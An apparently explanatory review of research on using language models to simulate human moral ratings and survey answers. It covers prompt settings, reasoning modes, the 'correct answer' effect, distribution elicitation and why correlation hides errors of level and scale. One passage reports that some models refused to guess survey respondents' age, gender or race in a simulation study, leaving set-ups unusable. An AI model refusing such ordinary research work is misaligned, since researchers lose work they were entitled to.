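A defender of the 0.95 result can reply that contamination with a scenario's text doesn't matter much, because the text contains no ratings. Reading about the pony many times would not reveal how people rated the whipping. The personality questions partly support this reply. GPT-4 had probably trained on plenty of text about the DSM-5 and astrology, but it still had to produce averages that nobody had measured.

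*Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) provides related evidence from word ratings. Trott gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions that human raters had received and compared its answers with six published sets of ratings. One of them, the Glasgow Norms, rates words on nine qualities. Trott used 379 ambiguous words from it, each with a note on the meaning, such as "bow (ribbon)" and "bow (ship)". He measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order of the items rather than the exact numbers.

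The rank correlation was 0.81 for how concrete a word is, 0.76 for how pleasant, 0.47 for how masculine or feminine, and 0.39 for dominance. All nine qualities come from the same dataset, so GPT-4 should have been accurate on all of them if it had been reproducing the dataset from memory. The uneven results suggest instead that it estimates some qualities better than others, although noisier human ratings of dominance could explain part of the difference. GPT-4 may still have memorized a few of the ratings.

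The reply is weaker when a scenario's text comes with a description of what it is for. A paper that sorts its statements into morally good and morally bad ones, for instance, gives away much of the answer. Imagine a collection in which a third of the scenarios average -2.5, a third 0 and a third +2.5, with item means inside each third scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.7. A model that had memorized only which third each scenario belonged to, and always answered with that third's average, would reach a correlation of

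$$\sqrt{\frac{4.17}{4.17 + 0.49}} \approx 0.95$$

where 4.17 is the variance between the thirds and 0.49 the variance within them. So a model could do very well on such a collection without having memorized a single rating. But it would not need to have seen the paper either, since almost anyone can sort arson from rescue by reading the sentence.

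## Eliciting answers, and the missing spread of opinion

Even when a model has never seen a scenario, its rating depends on how a researcher asks for it. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues used one model, put four example ratings in each prompt and did not describe the rater. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently. Some of these choices shift a model's average answer, and others change how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. People often disagree widely about a scenario, but the usual ways of questioning a model reproduce very little of that disagreement.

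### Choices that affect the answers

A researcher has to pick a version of a model and, for many models, a temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Near *T* = 0 the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model answers -3 with probability 0.9 and -2 with probability 0.1. At *T* = 2 those probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and at *T* = 0.5 they become about 0.99 and 0.01.

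Newer models may not need example ratings. Dillion, Liu and colleagues included none in their 2026 prompts, and the models' ratings still correlated highly with people's. Researchers also decide whether to include a persona, how to order the answer options, and whether to ask several questions in one prompt. If they ask several, the model produces each answer from text that includes its earlier answers.

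Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices matter by simulating the same 85 participants with each of 252 combinations of settings. The participants had completed two questionnaires, one measuring the belief that people generally get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Cummins varied the model, the temperature (or, for reasoning models, the amount of reasoning), the personal details in the prompt, and the number of questions per prompt.

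Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among the real participants, but the correlation ranged from -0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones. In one set-up with GPT-3.5, when only the temperature changed, the correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, zero at 0.5 and -0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could therefore have found a positive relationship, a negative one or none, using settings that all seemed reasonable.

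A sample of 85 is small, so the human figure of 0.26 is uncertain too. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations typically missed the human figure by 0.26, so an average set-up did about as well as a second small group of people would. But sampling error among people can't explain why the simulations differed so much from each other, since they all simulated the same 85 participants. Randomness in the models' answers probably doesn't explain it either, because the set-ups with a temperature of zero covered the same range.

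Cummins then repeated a well-known simulation that Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. In it, a language model predicts one of a voter's survey answers from the others, and researchers check whether the predicted answers are correlated in the same way as the real ones (whether churchgoing is linked to a certain vote, for instance). Cummins tried 66 set-ups on 500 respondents to a 2016 American election survey. Thirteen gave no usable result, partly because models refused to guess a respondent's age, gender or race. In the other 53, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulation.

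Also, no set-up worked well on every test. GPT-3.5 with full personal details and a temperature of 1.5 did best on the election survey but worse than most set-ups at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the simulation has to reproduce, then choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on the rest. This worked well for the election survey, where the best set-up scored 0.88 on the first half of the respondents and 0.80 on the second. It failed for the two questionnaires, where the best set-up matched the correlation in the first half almost perfectly (0.169 against 0.165) but gave -0.02 in the second half, when the human correlation was 0.36. The first match was probably luck, because each half contained so few people.

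Neither of Cummins's tests used moral scenarios, and both depended on telling individuals apart. Several models, asked in different ways, have produced correlations above 0.9, so the average rating of a clearly bad act may be much less sensitive to settings. Cummins's results are more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate relationships between answers.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can switch the written reasoning on or off in many recent models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two modes in five models that were at or near the frontier in April 2026. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless violations of taboos and policy dilemmas such as autonomous weapons. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

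Reasoning changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Most of the disagreement between models concerned 21 scenarios, many of which philosophers also dispute. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. On four of the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed without reasoning, one model disagreed with the rest when reasoning was on. Madur notes that the gain in agreement would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons made. If the gain is real, a researcher who uses several models as separate participants would get even less disagreement with reasoning switched on.

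Reasoning mode also differs between models. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639, so Claude's stable verdicts may partly reflect how little it reasoned. But length can't fully explain this stability, because Gemini wrote 532 tokens and was just as stable. Gemini's lowest setting does not turn reasoning off completely, so its comparison was between very little reasoning and slightly more.

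Madur collected no human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which mode comes closer to people's judgements. A change from -3 to -1 on a rating scale also wouldn't show up in a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers who simulate raters should report which mode they used and, ideally, try both.

### The "correct answer" effect

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) gave an early warning about missing disagreement. It tested text-davinci-003, the same model that had produced the correlation of 0.95, on experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated 28 published psychology studies with new participants. Park and colleagues used the 14 studies that would work as plain text and ran each about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, treating each run as a participant.

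Six of the 14 studies could not be analysed as planned, because the model gave the same answer in nearly all runs to a question the analysis depended on. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the remaining eight, while the human participants in Many Labs 2 had reproduced it in four.

Park and colleagues call this uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model responds to a matter of opinion as if it had one correct answer. They apply the term when at least 99% of runs produce the same answer. One example is the version of the trolley problem in which someone can save five people by pushing a large man in front of the trolley. When asked whether the push was permissible, the model's answer was "impermissible" in all 1,030 runs. Of the 6,842 people who had answered the same question in Many Labs 2, 17% judged the push permissible.

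Some of these answers depended on the order of the options. When asked for its political orientation, the model chose the last option, "strongly conservative", in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the list, it chose the new last option, "strongly liberal", in 99.3%. Its answer also reversed on a question about how much praise a company chairman deserves for a decision with a helpful side effect. It chose "a lot of praise" in 99% of runs with the original order and "no praise" in 96% with the order reversed.

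Six of the nine uniform answers, including the verdict on pushing the man, still appeared in at least 90% of runs after the order of the options was reversed. A uniform answer may therefore reflect the content of the question or just the order of the options, and researchers can find out which by reversing the list.

Although the chosen label was an accident of layout, it also affected later answers. When Park and colleagues asked which moral concerns matter most, the runs labelled liberal produced answers somewhat more like those of human liberals than the runs labelled conservative did. But even the answers from the liberal runs were closer to those of human conservatives.

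Uniform answers are still a problem in models newer than those of 2022. In Madur's experiment, each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and its three verdicts within a mode differed on at most seven scenarios. Three of the five models ran at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all variation, but the other two did not.

### Why asking again does not add participants

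Repeated sampling treats a model's many answers to one question as if they came from many people. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails. When the prompt stays the same, runs differ only in the random draw from the model's probabilities. How often an answer appears therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to it, or loosely, on the model's confidence.

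If a model gives the answer "wrong" a probability of 0.98 for some act, about 980 of a thousand runs will return "wrong", whether 98% of people would call the act wrong or only 60%. Abdurahman and colleagues compare these repeated runs to asking one participant the same question over and over.

Aher and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. This doesn't recover the spread of human opinion, because nothing in the model's training makes those probabilities match the share of people who hold each view.

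To measure how much variation was missing, Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times, at the settings that allow the most variation. They compared its answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. Across six areas of morality, such as care, loyalty and purity, the variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than the variance of people's answers, which makes its standard deviation about 7 to 11 times smaller.

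The human sample was unusually diverse, which makes the gap look larger than it would with only Americans, but that diversity is unlikely to account for a factor of 43.

Raising the temperature would increase the variation, but it would not make it resemble human disagreement. A higher temperature shifts probability toward lower-ranked tokens by the same rule for every scenario, whether or not people disagree about it. Some of the models Cummins tested wrote nonsense at a temperature of 1.5.

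### Personas and the question of whose average

Researchers use persona prompts, which describe a different person in each run, to try to get the range of answers that different participants would give. Park and colleagues tried this with the question about pushing the man, assigning each run a random combination of characteristics such as age, race, religion and education. In all 982 runs, the model still answered that the push was impermissible.

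Dillion, Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test with Llama 3.3 on the international survey of family values. They took 500 real respondents from each of the 32 countries and gave the model seven facts about each person: sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. They compared the model's answers to 36 questions with the respondent's own. The correlation over about 547,000 answers was 0.28, which means the personas carried some information about individuals, but not much.

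A few demographic facts don't determine most of a person's opinions. Two retired Catholic women from the same Polish village may disagree about whether mothers of small children should work, but if the prompt describes them identically, the model's most likely answer will be the same for both. A simulated sample can therefore show differences between groups while losing most of the differences within them. The title of a 2025 article by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warns that models used in place of participants can "flatten identity groups".

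If a model mostly returns something like an average, it matters whose average it is. Like Dillion and colleagues, Abdurahman and colleagues argue that models mainly reflect people in Western societies. They cite earlier research in which a model was less similar to people in less Western samples. In their own comparisons, however, ChatGPT did not match any one group of people. On a personality questionnaire, it scored as more agreeable than liberals, moderates and conservatives, so no mixture of the three groups would have the same average.

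The family survey partly supports the claim about Western societies. GPT-4.1 predicted average answers most accurately for the United States and least accurately for Japan. Llama 3.3 was also least accurate for Japan, but it was most accurate for India and South Africa, with the United States third. France, though Western, was among the five countries that each model predicted worst.

### Measuring how far two distributions differ

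Comparing a model's spread with people's requires a measure that takes in every answer option. One of the simplest is total variation distance. If *pᵢ* is the share of people who choose option *i*, and *qᵢ* is the share of the model's answers that fall on it, the distance is

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between the two distributions is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to other options to make the distributions match. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

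Park and colleagues report the figures for a question about how much blame the company chairman deserves when the side effect of his decision is harmful. On a scale from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot of blame), 4,000 people and 520 runs of text-davinci-003 answered as follows:

| Degree of blame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | under 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 15% | 24% | 49% |
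| Model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At option 7 the shares differ by 0.51. At the other six options the differences also add up to 0.51, because that is the share of people who chose them. Half of the total is

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}(0.51 + 0.51) = 0.51$$

About half of the model's answers would have to move.

People's average answer on this question was about 6. A model that answered 6 every time would match that average almost exactly, but its total variation distance from the distribution of human answers would be 0.76, because only 24% of people chose 6.

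Total variation distance doesn't account for how far apart the options are. Earth mover's distance does, by multiplying each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves. By that measure, always answering 7 and always answering 6 are about equally wrong, at just under one point each. A third measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, also compares the shares option by option, and in the results below it ranks the methods much as total variation distance does.

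### Asking for the distribution directly

Dillion, Liu and colleagues argue that much of the missing disagreement comes from the way researchers question the models. They propose asking a model to estimate how a group of people would answer, instead of treating it as a participant. They recruited 727 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 144 moral scenarios from -4 to 4. Half of the scenarios came from the 2023 study and half were rewordings of them. They then compared five ways of getting a distribution of ratings from GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B.

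The baseline method was to sample 500 ratings of each scenario at a temperature of 1. The second was to ask the model what proportion of people would choose each of the nine ratings. The third was to ask for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, then build a bell curve from them and cut it off at the ends of the scale. The fourth added questions to the third about how lopsided the distribution was, how heavy its tails were and whether it had two peaks. The last averaged the stated proportions with the bell curve.

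They applied the same methods to 36 questions from the family survey, using GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. The survey figures below are for all 32 countries combined, and persona prompts appear only for Llama. Each number is an average total variation distance from people's answers, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Method | Moral scenarios, four models | Moral scenarios, GPT-5 | Family survey, GPT-4.1 | Family survey, Llama 3.3 |
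|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Persona prompts | – | – | – | 0.37 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Expanded description | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Proportions | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Asking GPT-5 for proportions halved the distance between its answers and the raters' on the moral scenarios, to 0.27. Part of that remaining distance must be sampling error among the raters. If 100 people rate a scenario on which opinion is evenly divided over nine options, even a perfect forecast would be about 0.11 away from their answers.

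Weaker models had trouble with proportions. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Qwen and GPT-3.5 did worse with proportions than with repeated sampling, as measured by earth mover's distance (1.92 against 1.16 for Qwen, and 1.61 against 1.43 for GPT-3.5). Asking for a mean and a standard deviation was more reliable across models, perhaps because two numbers are easier to produce than nine that must add up to 1.

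The comparison on the moral scenarios is slightly unfair to repeated sampling, because its prompt was about how ethical the scenario was, which invites the model's own verdict, while the other prompts were about a sample of human participants. The family survey avoids this problem because its repeated prompt had the model answer as one randomly selected participant from the sample. The distances were still 0.52 and 0.55, so mentioning other people is not enough to produce the missing spread of opinion. The most typical answer is probably the best guess for any randomly selected participant, so the model gives it every time. A question about proportions requires an answer that includes the spread.

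Almost any reasonable spread of answers gives a shorter distance than no spread, so a shorter distance does not show that the model knows which scenarios divide people. In the example of the blameworthy chairman, a forecaster who knew only that people would answer near the top of the scale could put a third of the answers on each of 5, 6 and 7 and cut the distance from 0.51 to 0.28.

A better test is whether the model predicts more disagreement for the scenarios on which people disagree more. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated 0.53 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. These estimates are useful for choosing scenarios to pilot, but their correlations are far below those for item means, which exceed 0.9 for the same models.

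The method also can't show how one person's judgements relate to each other, which simulated participants were supposed to do. Forecasts for the wallet scenario and the cheating partner may both be accurate without showing whether the people who condemn the theft also object to forgiving the partner. Studying that requires sets of answers that each come from one person. Persona prompts produce such sets, but they recovered little about individuals. Dillion, Liu and colleagues accept this limit and say that their method estimates variation in a population, not the judgements of particular people.

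### Whether a model can flag its own errors

Researchers could still use an imperfect simulation if they could tell from the model's output which answers to distrust. Dillion, Liu and colleagues therefore had the three GPT models rate each scenario and then give a confidence score from 1 to 7 for the rating. Confidence was lower on scenarios where people disagreed more, with correlations from -0.22 for GPT-3.5 to -0.44 for GPT-5.

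The models' confidence was a poor guide to their error. If confidence were informative, a model's ratings would be closer to people's when its confidence was high, so confidence and error would be negatively correlated. The correlation was -0.21 for GPT-3.5 and -0.02, or essentially zero, for GPT-5. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.20, so the more confident ratings tended to be further from people's.

The wording of the question could explain part of this. It asked about confidence in the model's own moral rating, and high confidence in a verdict doesn't imply that most people share it. In the family survey, however, the models stated their confidence in an estimate of people's average answer, which is what a researcher would want to know. Across the 36 questions with all countries combined, Llama 3.3's confidence was somewhat informative, with a correlation of -0.39, while GPT-4.1's was misleading,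 at 0.35.

GPT-5's confidence was a better guide to the accuracy of its estimated proportions for the moral scenarios, correlating at -0.39 with total variation distance. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was 0.28, again in the wrong direction. A researcher would have to check a model's confidence against human ratings before using it to decide which scenarios still need human raters.

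## Scoring agreement: what a high correlation leaves out

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement. Dillion and colleagues used the correlation, *r*, which misses some kinds of error completely.

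### What *r* ignores

Let *xᵢ* be the average human rating of scenario *i* and *yᵢ* the model's rating of it. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over all the scenarios. Subtracting the averages removes any difference in level, so a model that rates every act two points too high loses nothing. Dividing by the two square roots removes any difference in scale, so a model that doubles every rating loses nothing either.

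Suppose people and three invented models rate four acts from -4 to +4:

| Act | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | 0 | -4 | -1 |
| 2 | -1 | 1 | -2 | -2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Model A adds two points to people's ratings, and model B doubles them. For model B, the four products in the top line of the formula add up to 10, and the bottom line is also 10 (the square root of 5 times the square root of 20), so *r* is exactly 1. Model A also scores 1, although it rates none of the acts as bad. Model C's ratings are all within one point of people's, but it puts two pairs of acts in the wrong order and scores only 0.6.

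Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new measuring instrument with an established one. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, call correlation misleading for this purpose because paired readings that fall on any straight line correlate perfectly, even when the two instruments give different values.

### Measures of error and concordance

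The simplest alternative is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's rating and people's. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the distances before averaging them and then takes the square root, so it gives extra weight to large misses:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - x_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i)^2}$$

Both are in points on the rating scale, and 0 is perfect. The concordance coefficient instead runs from -1 to 1, like *r*, but falls when levels or scales differ:

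$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the standard deviations of people's and the model's ratings across the scenarios. If the two sets of ratings have the same average and the same standard deviation, concordance equals *r*. A difference in either moves concordance closer to 0.

The three invented models score as follows:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
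|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Concordance | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

These measures can rank models differently. Model C has a smaller root-mean-square error than model B but also a lower concordance. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* (2019) shows that this combination is possible in general. Model B has the higher concordance because that measure reflects whether the order is right, while the error measures depend only on distances.

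The choice of measure can also change which model looks most human. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' choices in moral scenarios with people's. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, scoring 0.65 to the older Claude 3 Haiku's 0.45, so a researcher selecting for agreement alone would have picked it. But GPT-4o-mini was overconfident in ambiguous scenarios, where Claude 3 Haiku came much closer to people's level of hesitation. On the measure of hesitation, people scored 0.6, Claude 3 Haiku 0.5, and the GPT and Claude 4.5 models 0.2 or less.

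### Near-perfect correlation with gaps on 52 of 60 scenarios

Matthew Grizzard, whose 2021 paper supplied some of the original 464 scenarios, applied this criticism to moral ratings. He and six colleagues published *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from text-davinci-003, which had produced the correlation of 0.95, and the newer GPT-4o.

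Wu and Dreher (2026) report in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* that human and model averages in their preregistered study were "almost perfectly correlated". But ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

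The number of gaps is a poor guide to their size, because with hundreds of raters even a small gap can be statistically reliable. If all 940 people rated an act and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of 0.13 points would be reliable. The two samples of Americans who rated the campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners differed by more than that, 0.67 points, though they answered slightly different questions. A good benchmark for the 52 gaps would be the number of gaps between two human samples that answered the same question.

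Grizzard and colleagues also counted how many different scores each source used across the 60 situations. One model used nine and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. Part of that difference may come from averaging, because the mean of many whole-number ratings can fall almost anywhere on the scale. A single answer usually falls on one of the scale's points, so one human participant would not produce 57 different values either. But when a model gives two acts the same score, researchers can't use its scores to tell which act people consider worse. Ohio State University reports that ChatGPT gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

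### How plainly good and plainly bad acts raise *r*

A model can get the same high correlation even if its ratings only separate good acts from bad ones. Suppose half the acts in a collection are plainly good, with human averages around +3, and half are plainly bad, with averages around -3. Within each half, the averages have a standard deviation of 1. A model that gives every good act one rating and every bad act a lower one would still correlate highly with the human averages.

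The calculation is the same as for the imagined model that had memorized only which third of a collection each scenario belonged to. The distance between the halves contributes 3² = 9 to the variance of the human averages, and the differences within them contribute 1² = 1, so

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{9}{9 + 1}} \approx 0.95$$

This rater gives murder and rudeness the same rating. For milder acts, whose averages are around +1 and -1, a rater with the same knowledge would score only √(1/2), or about 0.71. If every act were bad, the rater would rate them all the same, and *r* could not be calculated.

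A real model does try to distinguish one bad act from another, but *r* barely registers whether it succeeds. Suppose that a model's ratings have the same averages and spread as people's in both halves, and that within each half they correlate with people's at *w*. The overall correlation is then

$$r = \frac{9 + w}{10}$$

A model that cannot rank acts within a half (*w* = 0) scores 0.90, and one that ranks them perfectly scores 1.00, so the full range of this ability covers one-tenth of the scale. A model with moderate ability (*w* = 0.5) scores 0.95, the same as the rater who can only tell good acts from bad ones.

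Bland and Altman note that correlation grows with the range of the sample, so researchers partly determine *r* when they choose their items. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which is not about moral ratings, compared AI judges with human raters on 300 samples of model behaviour. It drew the samples from the low, middle and high thirds of the AI judges' scores, and warns that this deliberately widened range improves the agreement figures.

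How much this effect contributes to the original 0.95 depends on the mix of acts in the 464 scenarios. Including neutral acts would not prevent it, as the example with three categories showed. If most of the acts were bad, the effect could account for less of the correlation, so 0.95 would be more impressive.

### Agreement within the good acts and within the bad acts

Schröder and colleagues published the average human and GPT-4o-mini ratings for 30 of the 464 scenarios, so the two can be compared directly. They needed these ratings for an experiment on reworded scenarios, but the figures here cover only the original versions. The average human rating was good for 16 of the acts and bad for 14. Schröder and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's. The other figures were calculated for this report from the published averages.

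A rule that gives all the good acts one rating and all the bad acts another correlates with people's average ratings at 0.992, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with them at 0.991. Any finer distinctions in the model's ratings therefore did not raise its correlation above the rule's.

Among the 16 good acts alone, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's is -0.09. Among the 14 bad acts, it is 0.56. A few of the ratings show where the differences lie:

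| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Housing a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |
| Offering to pay off a bereaved friend's debts | 3.26 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Declining a well-paid job with a weapons maker | 2.40 | 3.86 |
| Whipping a pony for breaking loose | -1.96 | -3.58 |
| Executing surrendering enemy troops | -2.49 | -4.00 |
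| Eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue | -2.82 | -4.00 |
| Shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage | -3.49 | -4.00 |

People rated housing the children and declining the job a full point apart, while the model rated them 0.03 points apart. People also rated shaking the baby a full point lower than executing the troops, while the model gave both the lowest possible rating.

GPT-4o-mini shows the same tendency toward extreme ratings that Grizzard and colleagues found. It rates 29 of the 30 acts further from zero than people do. Of its 30 average ratings, 26 lie within half a point of an end of the scale, while none of the human averages do. On average, it rates the good acts 0.69 points too high and the bad acts 1.11 points too low. These errors nearly cancel, so the average difference over all 30 acts is only -0.15, and a researcher who checked only this figure might conclude that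 the model was well calibrated.

A Bland–Altman plot would make the problem easy to see. It plots the difference between two ratings of each item against their average, so errors that change direction across the scale form a slope. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones. The slope is clear in a Bland–Altman plot but hard to see in a scatterplot of the same data, which have a rank correlation of 0.94.

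Concordance has a stricter formula than correlation, but combining good and bad acts still inflates it. GPT-4o-mini's concordance with people is 0.96 over all 30 acts, but -0.03 within the good acts and 0.05 within the bad ones. The overall figure is high because the human averages are widely spread, with a standard deviation of 2.89. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* derives the limits on concordance for a given error. On ratings with this spread, those limits are 0.92 and 0.96 for any model with GPT-4o-mini's root-mean-square error of 1.00, whatever the pattern of its errors. The wide spread does not improve the mean absolute error, which is 0.89 points.

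Each group has so few acts that the correlations within them are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about -0.56 to 0.42 for the good acts and 0.05 to 0.84 for the bad ones. The correlation for the bad acts depends heavily on two of them, the pony and the elevator door closed on an elderly neighbor, and falls to 0.27 without them. One of the model's average ratings looks distorted by a single stray answer. Lending someone a coat in the cold averaged 3.04 over ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 2.47, which is what nine answers near 3.8 and one of -4 would produce. Leaving out the coat changes the correlation for the good acts only slightly, to -0.06.

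The narrow range within each group also lowers *r*, for the same reason that the wide range of the whole set raises it. The human averages for the good acts have a standard deviation of only 0.30. If the random split between original and reworded versions was even, about 187 people rated each act, so a typical average is accurate to about 0.1 points. Sampling error is therefore not the main cause of the low correlation.

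An ordinary participant might do no better than the model within these groups. Individual ratings of an act vary by 1.4 to 1.8 points around its average, far more than the averages in either group vary among themselves. If that variation is mostly specific to the act, one person's ratings would correlate with the averages at only about 0.2 within each group, and at about 0.87 over all 30 acts. GPT-4o-mini's correlation is higher than that on the full set and probably on the bad acts. But a researcher who replaces a whole sample with a model wants it to be as accurate as the sample's average.

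These results come from one small model and 30 acts that Schröder and colleagues chose for rewording. With the data that Dillion and colleagues posted, other researchers could compute separate correlations for the good acts and the bad acts across all 464 scenarios.

### Whether the right order is enough

A defender of simulated ratings can reply that errors in their level often don't matter. Dillion and colleagues recommend models for piloting, and a pilot may only need to identify which acts people will condemn. For example, *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of retracted information, needed one harmless act and one clearly immoral one. A model could pick suitable acts even if it exaggerated the ratings.

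However, the model has to order the acts correctly at the level of detail the study requires. Many experiments need two acts that people consider equally bad, so that the acts differ only in the feature under study. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o-mini would accept the executed troops and the shaken baby as a perfect match, since both scored -4.00, even though people's ratings of the two differ by a full point.

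A second reply is that researchers can correct errors of level and scale. They collect human ratings for some scenarios, find the straight line that best converts the model's ratings into people's, and apply it to the rest. For the 30 acts, the line is

$$\text{predicted human rating} = 0.19 + 0.76 \times \text{model's rating}$$

The correction works well, at least on the same acts that determined the line:

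| Source of ratings | *r* | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rescaled | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| +3 for every good act, -3 for every bad act | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Rescaling removes more than 60% of the mean absolute error. The remaining average error, a third of a point, is about what a second group of people might produce. So if the only problem is that the model's ratings are too extreme, researchers can correct it with a modest amount of human data.

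But the rescaled model is only about as accurate as a rule that assigns +3 to every good act and -3 to every bad one. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because +3 and -3 happen to suit these acts and someone has to sort the acts first, whereas the model sorted them all correctly itself. Still, once rescaling has removed the exaggeration, these 30 acts provide hardly any evidence that the model's ratings reflect anything beyond which acts are good and which are bad.

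Rescaling also cannot separate identical ratings. It turns every -4.00 into -2.84, so the troops, the pizza and the baby remain tied. It cannot correct the order of two acts either, because a rising line keeps the higher rating higher. Any curve that always rises has the same two limits.

Rescaling with a single line can move some of the model's differences further from people's. People rated whipping the pony and shaking the baby 1.53 points apart, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 0.42 apart. Rescaling shrinks the model's difference to 0.32, because it multiplies every difference by 0.76 to bring the good and bad acts closer together. A line fitted to the bad acts alone would multiply the differences by about 1.6. A curve that stretches the ends of the scale could help, but 14 acts are too few to estimate its shape with much confidence.

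Errors that depend on what a scenario means are even harder to correct. If a model misreads an unusual scenario and gives it the same rating as a familiar one, the fitted line adjusts both ratings equally, and a reader can't tell from the ratings alone which one is wrong.

When a model simulates participants in an experiment, its most serious error is to miss an effect that people show. Wu and Dreher had five models judge a physician who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing and either keeps silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across all average ratings of the physician's character and four possible motives, the models' root-mean-square errors were 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale. For character alone, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's across the four versions of the story, based on only four pairs of averages. Yet the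 model rated the silent physician 4.09 and the one who went to the newspaper 4.08, a difference that no plausible rescaling would turn into a preference for either.

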